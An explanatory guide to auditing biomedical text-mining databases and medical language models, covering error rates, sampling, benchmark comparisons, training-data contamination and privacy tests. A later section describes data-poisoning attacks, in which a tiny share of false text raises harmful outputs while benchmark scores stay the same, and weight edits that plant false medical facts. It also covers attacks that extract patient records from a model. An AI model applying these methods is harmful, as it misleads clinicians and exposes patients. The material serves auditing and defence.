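About one in four of the disease identifiers the software assigns is wrong, and it misses about one gene in five. Disease precision is slightly lower than in the previous version (77.1%), while recall rose by seven points. The cell line scores may come from very few cases, since 19 correct answers out of 22 would give exactly this recall. AIONER's training data also included BioRED's training abstracts, so an auditor should expect lower scores on papers that other people labelled under different rules.

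BioREx extracted relations from BioRED with an F1 of 79.6% using PubMedBERT as its encoder, and 82.0% after Wei and colleagues replaced PubMedBERT with LinkBERT. Before using such a figure, an auditor should find out what counts as correct. On the related BioREDirect benchmark, Mraz and colleagues report that PubMedBERT scores 0.75 for finding which pairs of entities have a relation, but only 0.56 when it must also name the right type. The benchmark supplies the correct entities, so neither score reflects errors in recognizing or normalizing them.

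### How errors compound

A relation reaches the database only if the software finds both entities and then the relation between them. If recall is 0.90 for each entity and 0.80 for the relation, and errors are independent, about 65% of relations reach the database (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.648).

Errors are rarely independent. A long sentence full of abbreviations can make all three steps fail at once, and because these losses overlap, more relations survive than if the errors were independent. Without assuming independence, we can infer from the three recalls only that between 60% and 80% of relations survive. The figure is 60% if no relation suffers more than one error, and 80% if every entity error falls on a relation that the last step would have missed anyway.

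PubTator's database may hold only about half of the gene–disease relations that abstracts state. This rough estimate multiplies gene recall (0.794), disease recall (0.834) and the relation F1 (0.82, used in place of recall), which gives 0.54. Precision compounds in the same way. If identifier errors are independent, both identifiers in a gene–disease pair are right about 68% of the time (0.906 × 0.753), before counting the relation model's mistakes.

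The software is more likely to capture a fact that several papers report. With a 65% chance of extracting the fact from each paper, it has a 96% chance of extracting it from at least one of three (1 − 0.35³). The facts it misses are therefore mostly new findings from a single paper, which may be exactly what a researcher is searching for. Repetition doesn't help when the software fails on the same unusual gene name every time, and each additional paper is another chance to add a false entry.

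### Why rare relations have lower precision

Suppose a model has 80% recall and 80% precision on a million sentences, of which 2% state the relation. It finds 16,000 of the 20,000 true cases and raises 4,000 false alarms. Those false alarms come from the other 980,000 sentences, so the false alarm rate is 0.41%. If the relation is rarer but recall and the false alarm rate stay the same, the model finds fewer true cases while the number of false alarms hardly changes.

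| Sentences stating the relation | True cases found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16,000 | 4,000 | 80% |
| 0.5% | 4,000 | 4,061 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 4,078 | 16% |

Precision equals rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)), where r is recall, f is the false alarm rate and π is the share of sentences that state the relation.

Benchmark abstracts contain unusually many relations. The BioREDirect test set has 6,036 relations in 400 abstracts, or about 15 each, while PubTator's 33 million relations come from about 36 million abstracts, or less than one each. Missed relations and different counting rules explain some of the gap, but probably not a factor of 16. The false alarm rate may also be lower outside the benchmark, because a sentence that names no gene can't produce a false gene–disease relation. An auditor can't determine this by calculation and has to check the database itself.

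### Auditing a finished database

The auditor first decides whether to sample relations or distinct pairs. PubTator's 33 million relations cover 8.8 million distinct pairs, so a sample of relations favours pairs that appear in hundreds of papers. Such a sample is suitable for estimating how often an extracted statement is right. To estimate the share of listed facts that are true, the auditor should sample from the distinct pairs.

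A simple random sample can hide a weak category, so the auditor should divide the database into strata, for example by relation type, year, or whether one paper or many support the fact, and sample each one. Wei and colleagues, for example, ran 12 search queries for pairs of entities and checked the top 20 results of each. Overall, 216 of 240 articles (90%) supported a relation between the pair, but the figure was only 23 of 40 for gene–gene pairs (95% Wilson confidence interval 42% to 71%), compared with 193 of 200 for all other pairs (93% to 98%). The real uncertainty is wider, because the 40 gene–gene results came from only two queries and articles returned by the same query tend to be similar. The test sampled search results, not database entries, but the same approach works for both.

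The auditor estimates precision for the whole database by weighting each stratum's precision by its share of the entries. In an invented example, 90% of entries are chemical–disease relations and 10% are gene–gene relations. Curators check 200 of each and find 190 chemical–disease and 120 gene–gene entries correct. Pooling the sample would give 77.5%, which is too low because gene–gene entries make up half the sample but only a tenth of the database. The weighted estimate is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 91.5%. Its standard error is √(Σ W²p(1 − p)/n), where W is a stratum's share, p its precision and n its sample size. Here the standard error is 1.4 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 89% to 94%. The auditor should still publish the gene–gene result separately, because precision for users who study gene interactions is only 60% (interval 53% to 67%).

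The size of the database hardly affects these intervals. A sample of 200 entries gives about as precise an estimate for 33 million relations as for one million. If curators find no errors in 100 entries, the error rate could still be as high as 3%.

Curators who see the model's answer may just agree with it, so it is better to hide the model's label and confidence, show curators the passage with two entities marked, and ask them to choose the relation. The auditor should mix in passages where the model found no relation, so that curators can't assume every passage contains one. Two curators should label each passage separately, and a third should settle disagreements.

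The auditor should also report the curators' agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Two curators who agree on 90% of passages, when chance would produce 70%, have a kappa of 0.67. *Inference Gap in Domain Expertise and Machine Intelligence in Named Entity Recognition* (Dey, Powell and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.81 on Reddit posts about opioid use, after two annotators had discussed disagreements and revised the guidelines over several rounds. A low kappa may mean that the relation types are vague, in which case the model's "errors" are partly a matter of opinion.

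Each entry should link to its source sentence and record the paper's identifier, the position in the text and the model version. PubTator supplies the original wording for each entity, and Wiegers and colleagues call this perhaps the most important feature of their summary report, because it lets curators quickly see whether they agree with an identifier. When an abstract introduces a drug in one sentence and reports its effect in another, the link for that relation should cover both sentences.

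None of these checks reveals facts the model missed. To estimate recall, curators must read a random sample of abstracts without seeing the model's output, list every relation, and look each one up in the database.

Records of ordinary curation can't replace such an audit. Wiegers and colleagues added PubTator's suggestions to their work on the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database, which experts compile by hand. The curators used 48% of the 8,960 concepts PubTator identified in the first 661 papers, including 69% of the genes but only 14% of the diseases. The unused diseases weren't necessarily wrong, because the curators record a disease only when the paper links it to a chemical or gene, not when it mentions Parkinson's disease in passing, for example. The curators also weren't blinded, since they chose from a list of PubTator's suggestions. So far they use only the entities, and Wiegers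 and colleagues consider it an open question whether PubTator's relations would be useful for their database.

### Biomedical and general models, task by task

A general model such as GPT-5 can do many of these tasks from a written instruction, without fine-tuning. *Benchmarking GPT-5 for biomedical natural language processing* (Hou, Zhan and Zhang, 2025) compares GPT-5 on 12 datasets with the best published systems built for each task, typically fine-tuned models such as BioBERT and PubMedBERT.

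| Task | Measure | GPT-5 | Best task-specific system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | Accuracy | 94.1 | Over 50 points lower |
| Questions about abstracts (PubMedQA) | Accuracy | 73.4 | About the same |
| Chemical names | F1 | 88.6 | 95.0 |
| Disease names | F1 | 69.1 | 90.9 |
| Chemical–protein relations (ChemProt) | F1 | 61.6 | About 12 points higher |
| Summaries of single papers | ROUGE-L | About 21 | 43 |
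| Summaries of several studies | ROUGE-L | About 8 | 21 |

The MedQA result overstates GPT-5's advantage over medical models, because the comparison is with an older system that scored below 45%. The small version of MedGemma 2 scores 82.3%. The disease and summary results probably understate GPT-5's ability. The disease benchmark requires the exact boundaries of a name, so a model that marks "breast cancer" where the annotators marked "familial breast cancer" gets no credit. Fine-tuning teaches a model the annotators' habits, which an instruction may not convey. Inexact boundaries are still a problem for a database that needs exact names. GPT-5's summaries were usually shorter than the reference texts, which limits the overlap in wording that ROUGE-L measures.

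*Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks*, which covers text-mining tasks and nine sets of biomedical questions, describes a similar pattern. The models improved at clinical reasoning. They still had trouble marking exact names and summarising dense evidence, though the gap with fine-tuned systems was narrowing. Experts who reviewed the answers without knowing their source traced a substantial fraction of apparent errors to outdated or ambiguous benchmark labels. An auditor should therefore have someone read a sample of a model's apparent errors before counting them.

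Relation extraction shows the effect of vague labels most clearly. In June 2026, Mraz and colleagues prompted two families of open general models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, with descriptions of the relation types and a few examples. The best F1 either family reached over all relations was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for fine-tuned PubMedBERT. Much of the gap came from "association", the label annotators use when no specific type clearly applies. Gemma 4's largest version scored between 0.20 and 0.29 on it, depending on the set-up, while PubMedBERT scored 0.54. Gemma tended to predict a more specific type, which the text sometimes supported. One abstract states that the RNA molecule SNHG15 "was found to bind to miR-18a", yet the benchmark labels the pair an association, so "bind" counts as wrong.

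Mraz and colleagues also report macro-F1, which averages the scores for each relation type, so rare types count as much as common ones. By this measure the best general model leads, 0.45 to 0.38. But the lead depends on "conversion", where one chemical turns into another. The test set has only 13 examples of it, on which Gemma scored 0.69 and PubMedBERT zero. Without conversion, PubMedBERT averages 0.54 and Gemma 0.49. General models may well be better at rare relations, but 13 examples are too few to establish that.

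The errors also depend on how the developer poses the task. Asking about each pair separately found more relations but also produced more false ones, often by turning a chain such as "A affects B, which affects C" into a direct link from A to C. Asking for all relations at once gave higher precision and cost up to 25 times less. A team building a database for automatic use would probably prefer the higher precision, while a team whose curators check every entry can tolerate more false relations.

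Fine-tuning can close most of the gap between general and biomedical models in finding names. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Biomedical Named Entity Recognition* (Chen, Su and Sun, 2025) compares a fine-tuned general model, Qwen3-8B, with BioMedBERT (formerly PubMedBERT). The fine-tuned model scored 88.3 on disease names in NCBI-disease, against 87.8 for BioMedBERT and 67.4 for GPT-4 without fine-tuning. It trailed BioMedBERT on chemicals (91.9 to 93.3) and genes (81.4 to 84.5). On datasets that neither model had trained on, it led by 1.9 points on genes and trailed by 0.5 on chemicals. Both models did much worse on chemicals there, scoring around 74, mostly because they missed about a third of the names. The chemical dataset uses full papers instead of abstracts, so an auditor of a full-text database should not rely on scores from abstracts.

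Biomedical pretraining can be a disadvantage when the text is informal. When Dey and colleagues tested models on the Reddit posts, BioBERT generally did worse than the other encoders. DeBERTa-large, a general encoder, got an F1 of 0.61 with fine-tuning, and GPT-4o got 0.44 with prompting. Their confidence intervals overlap (0.43 to 0.62 and 0.37 to 0.51), so the size of DeBERTa-large's advantage is uncertain.

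### Medical fine-tuning on unfamiliar clinical tasks

The evidence is mixed on whether generative medical models have the expected advantage on clinical questions. In *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024) compared medical models with the general models they were built from. OpenBioLLM, for example, is a fine-tuned Llama 3. They used tests that were probably absent from the medical models' fine-tuning data, including case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*.

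| Test (%) | Llama 3 8B | OpenBioLLM 8B | Llama 3 70B | OpenBioLLM 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM cases | 64.3 | 30.0 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| *JAMA* cases | 57.1 | 17.9 | 65.0 | 66.4 |
| Whether one clinical statement follows from another | 74.1 | 44.9 | 79.4 | 80.9 |
| Recognising that a record lacks the answer | 56.3 | 1.6 | 91.7 | 62.9 |
| Diagnosis codes, exact match (F1) | 4.0 | 0.8 | 19.7 | 7.4 |

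The small medical model did worse than its parent model on every test. The large one matched its parent on the medical cases but was much worse at identifying when a record didn't contain the answer. This may be the most serious failure in the table for text mining, because a model that answers anyway will add invented facts to the database.

Some low scores reflect a lost ability to follow instructions more than lost medical knowledge. PMC-Llama, another medical model, scored 2.3% on the NEJM cases, far below random guessing, and gave usable answers only after Dorfner and colleagues rearranged the prompt. One exception was Med42-70B, which scored 56.5% on the NEJM cases, compared with 43.5% for the chat version of Llama 2, the model it came from.

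*Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) reports the opposite for reasoning questions, on which medical models beat Llama 2 at every size. The choice of tests may explain part of the disagreement, since medical fine-tuning data often resembles exam questions. The results of *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of real clinical text, are closer to those of Dorfner and colleagues. Most medical models trailed their general counterparts, which the study attributes partly to outdated base models and to training on research papers instead of patient records. The results for MedGemma 27B were more encouraging.

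MedGemma also stood out in later tests. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, it often ranked second, while the other medical models did no better than several general ones. The study cautions that this doesn't show medical fine-tuning is useless, because the models also differed in age, size and training. A fair test compares a medical model with the general model it was fine-tuned from, as Dorfner and colleagues did. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.2%. It was among the best at classifying specific disorders but scored 81.7% on management plans, compared with 96.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

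*From Small to Large* (November 2026) tested fourteen current models on 3,076 medical questions. MedGemma 27B outscored two larger general models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3. The strongest model exceeded the human expert score by 7.7 points on MedQA and marginally on PubMedQA, but scored below it on MedMCQA, another set of exam questions. Contamination, meaning test questions in the training data, could inflate any of these scores.

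### General models against specialized clinical tools

Doctors often use a finished product instead of a bare model. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, for example, are designed to answer clinical questions during patient care. On 12 June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone published a comparison in *Nature Medicine* that found general models outperformed both. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the comparison's methods and the dispute that followed.

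Oermann and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 against OpenEvidence and UpToDate on 500 questions from MedQA and HealthBench, with three AI models as judges. The general models won. Peer reviewers objected that these models might have seen the benchmark answers in training, so the team added 100 questions from real physicians' queries. Three doctors from a panel of 12 rated each answer without knowing which system wrote it, and the general models won again. OpenEvidence called for a retraction, alleging contaminated benchmarks and an undisclosed conflict of interest. Oermann stands by the study and says the team followed the disclosure rules. UpToDate objected that outsiders couldn't reproduce the sample because the team had published only some of the 100 questions.

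Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, got the opposite result. They asked 149 doctors to compare pairs of answers to 620 real questions in their own specialties, again without knowing which system wrote each answer. They scored each system by its win difference (wins minus losses, as a share of all comparisons). For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence's largest lead was in the quality of its sources.

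This study also has weaknesses. The questions came from OpenEvidence's users, and the company sent out the surveys and paid the doctors. About half of the doctors had OpenEvidence accounts, and the tool's lead was smaller among those without one. The lead also shrank to 14.1 points on HealthBench questions. GPT-5.5's answers were shorter in 83% of its comparisons, and doctors tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. Agreement between doctors was modest, with a kappa of 0.23 to 0.38 on most measures.

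Feng and colleagues also had AI models judge the same answers. The AI judges generally agreed with the doctors on the best system but ranked the others differently, and GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers. This weakens the AI-judged part of the *Nature Medicine* study but not the doctor-judged part, which still conflicts with Feng and colleagues' study. The two studies used different general models and questions, so both could be right about what they tested. Neither isolates the effect of medical training, because a finished tool also includes its own engineering and customization. Neither study measured whether patients did better.

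### When to choose each kind

A fine-tuned encoder is the better choice for extracting millions of facts of a fixed type if labelled examples exist. It takes little compute to run and learns the database's own labelling rules. The same applies to sorting messages or notes into a hospital's categories. In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, a general encoder with 100 million weights, fine-tuned on the hospital's own data, beat both a general and a medical generative model used without that data. Fine-tuning gave the encoder an advantage, but a hospital with labelled data faces the same choice between a fine-tuned encoder and a generative model that hasn't been trained on its data.

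A general generative model is a good starting point when labelled examples are scarce, when the relation types keep changing, or when the question requires reasoning across several facts. The developer should ask the model to quote the supporting sentence, then use a program to check that the quotation appears in the paper.

An open medical model such as MedGemma makes most sense when patient data must stay inside the hospital or computing power is limited. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma 4B's computing cost was 500 times lower than that of the most expensive model it was compared with, and that it performed only slightly worse than Gemma 3 on general tasks. The hospital should still test the medical model against the general model it came from, using the hospital's own notes.

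Combining the two kinds can work better than either alone. Wei and colleagues asked GPT-4 eight questions, such as which drugs treat breast cancer, and checked whether each cited paper supported the answer. Without a search tool, 2 of 36 citations supported the answer, compared with 22 of 34 with PubMed search and 279 of 292 with PubTator's extracted relations. Eight questions is a small sample, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Combining the two kinds also helps an auditor, who can follow each citation back to the paper.

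## Checking the training data

An auditor who can read a model's training text can check the text's sources, whether it includes questions from the tests used to score the model, and whether it contains false medical statements. If the text includes patient records, the auditor should also test whether the model reveals private information. Most developers publish too little for outsiders to run all these checks. An exception is MeditronFO, which the Swiss university EPFL released in 2026; its developers published the training data along with their own checks.

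### Where the text came from

In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five fully open general models and one open-weight model, Gemma 3, on 533,888 medical questions with answers. The questions come from four datasets. One of them, Curated QA, combines public collections of exam and patient questions. An open-weight general model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote the questions in the other three and, as the teacher model, the answers in all four.

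| Dataset | Source of the questions | Items at first | Removed for overlap with tests | Final items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated QA | Public sets such as MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and AfriMed-QA | 216,285 | 4,113 | 195,538 |
| Synthetic Curated QA | New questions modelled on five Curated QA examples at a time | 214,648 | 59 | 184,540 |
| Guidelines QA | About ten new questions for each of 14,192 guidelines | 145,367 | 7 | 129,767 |
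| Synthetic vignettes | New patient cases modelled on tricky ones written by clinicians | 24,061 | 18 | 24,043 |
| Total | | 600,361 | 4,197 | 533,888 |

An auditor can't tell from the name "clinical practice guidelines" that about half of the documents (7,216) are pages from Drugs.com, a drug information website, while 223 are from the World Health Organization. Many of the guidelines' licences forbid redistribution, so Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues released the list of sources and the download code, but not the texts. An auditor who wants to compare a question with its guideline has to download the guideline again, and the page may have changed since.

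Four clinicians reviewed the instructions for gpt-oss-120b and some sample questions before the final run. They narrowed an instruction that told the model to avoid outdated treatments, because hospitals with few resources may still depend on older ones. They also asked for more detail about where each case takes place and how the disease progresses. Low-quality guideline sources and US-centred wording were removed at their request. The review improved the instructions, but it can't establish that the 338,350 synthetic items in the final corpus are correct.

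If MeditronFO gives a wrong dose, an auditor can search its fine-tuning corpus and may find the sentence that caused the error. But the teacher model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote that sentence, and the teacher's training data is unpublished, so the auditor can't find out where the mistake started. MeditronFO was trained only by supervised fine-tuning, with no continued pretraining on medical text, so much of its medical knowledge must come from its general-purpose base model. For the largest version, that model is Apertus-70B, and auditors also need to search its pretraining data, which is public.

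An auditor who has the data and code can test the influence of one part of the data by retraining without it. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues did this with each dataset. Removing Curated QA lowered the 70-billion-weight model's average on four multiple-choice tests by 3.4 points. Removing any one of the synthetic sets lowered it by about a point or less, which is hard to tell from noise because two runs of the same recipe differed by 0.65 points. They also replaced the teacher model with another, Qwen3.8-27B. The fine-tuned model had lost some of its ability to follow formatting instructions, and the replacement recovered about a third of that loss, so part of it came from the first teacher's style of answering. A university can afford these experiments, since training took about 200 GPU-hours for the 70-billion-weight model and 7 for the 8-billion-weight one.

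### Test questions in the training data

A model that saw a test question in training may recall the answer without being able to work it out, which makes its score a poor guide to new cases. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues looked for this contamination in two steps. A program first flagged every training item that shared eight consecutive tokens with a test question. It then aligned the two texts token by token and removed the training item if they differed by no more than half.

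Suppose a test question begins "A 45-year-old man presents with crushing chest pain radiating to the left arm." The program would remove a training item that changes only the age, because the two still share a long run of tokens. It would probably miss "A man of 45 comes to hospital because his chest hurts and the pain spreads down one arm", which describes the same patient.

The program removed 4,197 of the 600,361 items, or 0.7%. Even this small share matters because the tests are much smaller than the training data. Of the removed Curated QA items, 2,856 matched MedMCQA, whose test has only 4,183 questions. If the developers had left them in, a large part of that test could have measured recall of the training data.

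Some contamination may remain. If any of the removed questions had already been used as examples for the synthetic sets, those sets could still contain reworded versions. The general models and the teacher may also have been pretrained on test questions. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives a hint about the teacher. The study removed answer options from MedQA's training questions and had models fill them in. The original LLaMA, whose fine-tuning data is public and doesn't include MedQA, reproduced 2.8% of the missing options exactly. Med-Llama-3, after fine-tuning on MedQA, reproduced 15.0%. But gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of MeditronFO's teacher, reproduced 14.2% without that fine-tuning. It may have been trained on the questions before, or it may be better at producing plausible wrong answers.

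An auditor can also test for contamination without access to the training data. *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* describes such a test for 106 published psychiatric cases. The researchers cut each case off after the third sentence and, in a separate test, at the midpoint, then asked the model for the exact sentences that followed. A word-for-word continuation is strong evidence that the case was in the training data, but a failure to produce one is weak evidence that it wasn't, because a model can memorize a diagnosis without memorizing the wording of the case.

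Contamination doesn't always change scores much. *MedPsy* (2026) reports six models' scores on seven medical tests before and after overlapping test questions were removed. The average scores fell by 0.15 to 0.46 points, and the ranking stayed the same. The largest drop on a single test was 2.9 points, for the small MedGemma 1.5. The general Qwen3 models lost slightly more on average than the MedPsy models of similar size, so the removed questions were probably just easier than the rest. Comparing models this way is useful because a falling score alone doesn't prove that a model had memorised anything.

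### How MeditronFO performs

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues compared MeditronFO with its base models and with MedGemma. The version built on Gemma 3 is the fairest to compare with MedGemma, because Google built MedGemma from the same model.

| Test (%) | Apertus-70B | Apertus-70B with MeditronFO | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 27B with MeditronFO | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 61.9 | 71.1 | 76.9 | 78.2 | 87.4 |
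| MedMCQA | 52.8 | 60.2 | 64.5 | 63.7 | 73.7 |
| PubMedQA | 74.7 | 74.9 | 76.5 | 76.7 | 77.6 |
| MedXpertQA (harder exam questions) | 13.0 | 17.3 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 25.2 |
| HealthBench (open-ended answers) | 39.4 | 49.3 | 55.4 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| Average of the five | 48.35 | 54.56 | 58.02 | 58.65 | 63.75 |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 35.7 | 40.3 | 47.3 | 45.9 | 48.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 63.4 | 42.9 | 74.7 | 54.7 | 73.4 |

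MeditronFO's training closed 40% of the gap between Apertus-70B and MedGemma (6.21 of 15.40 points). It raised Gemma 3's average by only 0.6 points, while Google's medical training raised it by 5.7. MedGemma's lead over the MeditronFO-trained Apertus therefore can't come only from its base model. Some of the lead could come from contamination, which outsiders can't rule out because they can't search Google's training data for the test questions.

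The Apertus version writes longer answers, and about half of its gain on HealthBench disappears after the adjustment for length. Its IFEval score also falls sharply, so a hospital that needs answers in a fixed format might prefer the original Apertus.

In another comparison, on 516 clinician-written cases, a majority of three AI judges preferred the Apertus version to the original Apertus (an 89.7% win rate, counting ties as half) but not to MedGemma (35.8%). The Gemma version did slightly better than MedGemma, with a 57.1% win rate. On answers that clinicians had already compared, the judges agreed moderately with unanimous clinicians (kappa of 0.56).

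Results can change between versions of a paper, so the paper's version matters as much as the model's. *Fully Open Meditron* (LiGHT Lab, EPFL, 2026), the project page for the first release, reports a gain of 12.8 points for the smaller Apertus-8B, while the latest paper reports 5.9. Most of the difference comes from PubMedQA, where the original Apertus-8B scored 37.6% in the earlier results and 74.3% in the later ones. The model hadn't changed, so the first scoring program probably misread many of its answers.

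### Errors in the training answers

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had the teacher model answer each multiple-choice question up to eight times and dropped the question if none of the answers matched the recorded one. This removed about 8% of the multiple-choice questions.

This is a lenient filter. A model guessing at random among four options would match the recorded answer at least once in eight tries 90% of the time (1 − 0.75⁸). The teacher wasn't guessing at random, but an item can still pass on one lucky answer with faulty reasoning. gpt-oss-120b had also written the recorded answers to the synthetic questions, so for those the filter only compared the model's answers with its own earlier answer. The filter can also discard good items. For 6.6% of the multiple-choice questions in Curated QA, all of the teacher's recorded attempts chose the same option, which differed from the human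 label. Some of those labels are probably wrong, but in other cases the teacher may have been wrong. The open-ended questions and the vignettes had no recorded answer to match, so they were not filtered.

Before the developers added this filter, one clinician read 60 synthetic items from an earlier version of the corpus and rejected 10 (16.7%), six for factual errors and four for unsafe recommendations. Because the sample was so small, the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 9% to 28%. At those rates, the final corpus of 533,888 items would contain between 50,000 and 150,000 bad items, or between 31,000 and 95,000 counting only its 338,350 synthetic items. The true number may be lower, since the developers responded to the audit by regenerating truncated answers and adding the filter. Because only one clinician reviewed the items, we also don't know how often a second would have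 disagreed.

Two AI judges, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma 4, checked the same 60 items. Each found 3 of the 6 factual errors and 1 of the 4 invented claims. They looked better as a general screen. Gemini flagged 9 of the 10 rejected items, but it also flagged 17 of the 50 that the clinician had accepted.

The judges later flagged 12.2% (Gemini) and 9.7% (Gemma) of the final corpus, based on samples of 200 items per dataset. These figures aren't reliable estimates of the error rate. If Gemini had still wrongly flagged a third of good items, as it did in the first 60, it would have flagged at least a third of the new sample even if every item were correct, so its earlier false alarm rate evidently doesn't apply to the new items. The judges also disagreed with each other: Gemini found factual errors in 26% of the synthetic vignettes and Gemma in 8%. A larger audit by two or more clinicians, with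 a separate sample from each dataset, would be more informative than another AI judge.

### Deliberate misinformation

Someone could also plant false medical claims in text that developers are likely to collect, an attack known as data poisoning. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises the best-known experiment, in which Alber and colleagues (2025) put false medical information into a popular training dataset and examined how models trained on it behaved.

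*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that when false text made up 0.001% of the training data, harmful completions rose by 4.8% on prompts designed to bring them out. Scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change, so a hospital that chose its model by those scores would not have noticed the problem.

Reading a random sample wouldn't help much either. In a corpus the size of MeditronFO's, 0.001% is about five items, though the share needed to do harm may be different in fine-tuning. An auditor would have to read about 240,000 items, or 45% of the corpus, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of those five. Provenance checks are more practical because an auditor can focus on the sources that anyone can edit.

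Alber and colleagues propose a defence that checks the model's output. It compares the medical claims in an answer with a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between drugs, diseases and other biomedical concepts, and flags claims that the graph doesn't support. The review reports a precision of 81.3%, a recall of 91.9% and an F1 of 85.7%. The first two figures would give an F1 of 86.3%, so one of the three is probably slightly off. At that precision, nearly one flag in five is a false alarm. The check could also flag a true finding that is too recent to be in the graph.

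Even a model trained on a clean corpus can contain planted falsehoods. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes how researchers inserted false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a finished model's weights, and tested the method on 1,025 such facts. The model's performance on other biomedical tasks stayed about the same. A hospital should therefore confirm that the file it downloaded is identical to the one the developer published.

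### Exact recall of patient records

MeditronFO's training data contains no patient records, but many clinical models are trained on real patient notes. The most direct way to test privacy is to check whether a model can reproduce a record, or a fact about a named patient, from its training data.

In an early study with reassuring results, *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021), Lehman, Jain and colleagues replaced the placeholders in MIMIC's notes with invented names and trained BERT on the result. They then had the model complete sentences of the form "Mr. John Smith is a patient with ..." and used its probabilities to rank possible diagnoses. The AUROC was 0.61, which is better than chance but much worse than the 0.93 they got by ranking diagnoses by how common they are. Adding the patient's name to every sentence in the training notes raised the AUROC only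 to 0.62.

These results apply to simple attacks on an encoder, and Lehman and colleagues warned that more sophisticated ones might succeed. Fine-tuned encoders are also hard to test for recall. *Exploring prompts to elicit memorization in masked language model-based named entity recognition* explains that fine-tuning replaces the model's word-prediction component with a classifier, so an auditor can't prompt the model to continue a passage.

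Auditors can test whether a generative model has memorized a training text by having it continue a passage. Li and colleagues gave models the first 50 tokens of a training text and checked whether the continuation matched the original for at least 30 tokens in a row. Me-LLaMA, a medical model trained on MIMIC-III notes, reproduced those notes this way 15.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the general model Llama 2.

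The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3 to diagnose patients from 10,000 Yale hospital records that still contained names and dates. Fine-tuning raised the share of continuations with a 30-token match from zero to 2.3% with a 50-token prompt, and from 7.2% to 28.2% with a 500-token prompt. Across 10,000 outputs, the model reproduced 3,192 identifiers (2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations). In 200 outputs that overlapped with the original notes, reviewers found 30 identifiers that the detection software had missed, and 98 sensitive details outside the standard definition of an identifier, such as a history of substance use. Automatically removing identifiers before training would therefore leave some private information behind.

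Stopping training early doesn't fully solve the problem of memorization. In a medical version of Llama 3, memorization had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, but diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

Some of the reproduced text reflects the standard phrases that fill hospital notes rather than memory of individual patients. A model that has learned Yale's templates could match 30 tokens of a note it has never seen. One example of a reproduced name is a doctor's signature on a scan report, which may appear in hundreds of notes. Comparing the model with itself before fine-tuning doesn't separate knowledge of templates from memory of a patient. To do that, the auditor should run the same test on held-out patients from the same hospital, whose records the developer left out of training.

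Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, compared a model's output for patients in its training data with its output for held-out patients. The model was trained on the coded records, not the notes, of 228,508 patients in MIMIC-IV, a newer release of MIMIC. Each diagnosis, drug or test result was a token. Given the first part of a record, the model predicted the next 100 tokens only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points better for training patients than for held-out ones, and only with a long prompt. They also tested prompts that each contained just enough of a record to identify one patient with depression. The model then generated the diagnosis in 16.4% of attempts for training patients and 16.8% for held-out ones, so the patients in the training data were no more exposed than the others.

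Their most sensitive test used canaries, artificial markers planted in training data to check whether a model memorizes them. They trained a second copy of the model after adding a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record. Nothing about a patient's illness predicts a random label, so the model can beat chance only by memorizing the record. The AUROC was 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for held-out ones, which indicates real but weak memorization. When they deliberately overtrained a model on 1,000 patients, it recovered the labels almost perfectly, so the test can detect strong memorization.

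Larger models memorise more, and Stibbe and colleagues' model has 49.5 million weights, compared with 8 billion for the Llama 3 model. The contrast with Li and colleagues' results therefore doesn't mean that coded records are safe and notes are not.

### Inferring that a patient was in the data

Membership inference means trying to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker already has the record, or something close to it, so the model doesn't need to reproduce anything. Learning that a record was included can still be damaging. If a hospital trained a model only on records from its HIV clinic, knowing that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

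The usual method relies on a model assigning higher probabilities to text it was trained on. Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, tested Llemr, a model that answers questions about MIMIC-IV records. They used 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 others. The average loss was 1.96 for the training pairs and 2.22 for the others, but the two groups overlapped so much that the AUROC was only 0.54. Rewording the questions and answers gave the same result, so an attacker wouldn't need the exact text.

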